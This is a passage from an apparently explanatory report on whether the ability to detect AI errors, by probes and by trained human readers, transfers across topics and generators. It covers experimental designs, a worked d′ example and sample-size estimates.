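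These findings are consistent with each other if a direction works across simple statements of fact but less reliably across different kinds of task, such as recalling a capital and solving a problem. The safest assumption for a developer is that a probe works only on the kinds of task it has been tested on.

### The same tests for people

People's detection skills can fail to transfer for similar reasons. A reader who has practised on history may have learned facts about history, and one who has practised on a single chatbot may have learned patterns in its output. Unlike a classifier, a reader also has years of prior knowledge, which varies by subject.

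Most experiments on training people tested them on new items but did not hold out a whole condition, such as a topic or generator. Two of these designs resemble a random split. Ma and colleagues' participants practised on claims about COVID-19, then judged new claims about the same disease. Milička and colleagues' participants practised and were scored on texts by one generator, GPT-4o.

After Stringham and colleagues' lesson on where a model fails, participants' predictions improved in most subjects but got much worse in some, such as moral scenarios. This is a reason to expect detection to transfer unevenly between subjects.

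The same study suggests that such lessons would transfer poorly between generators. A reader who learned GPT-3.5-turbo's five weak points in school mathematics would distrust GPT-4o on at least four skills where that model did not meet the researchers' cutoff for unreliability. This would mostly add false alarms. A habit such as looking up every citation seems more likely to transfer because it does not depend on one model's weaknesses, but that also needs testing.

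A grid for human readers needs an untrained group in every column, because some subjects are easier than others even without training. In an invented example, untrained readers have a d′ of 0.9 on history and 0.4 on medicine. After a course that uses only historical examples, a second group scores 1.3 on history and 0.5 on medicine. Most of the second group's score on medicine comes from knowledge they already had. The course added 0.4 on history and 0.1 on medicine, so a quarter of the gain transferred.

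The same design works for generators. One group would practise on answers from one model, and both groups would then judge another model's answers to the same questions. Someone would have to verify the new answers, since the two models will make different mistakes. If the new model makes fewer mistakes, the researchers should either balance the numbers of true and false answers or report H and F separately, because accuracy would change with the base rate.

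Such experiments would have to be large. If readers' d′ scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, an experiment needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.1. A study with about 25 people per group could detect a gain of 0.4 on the topic people had practised but miss a smaller gain on the new topic because it had too few participants.
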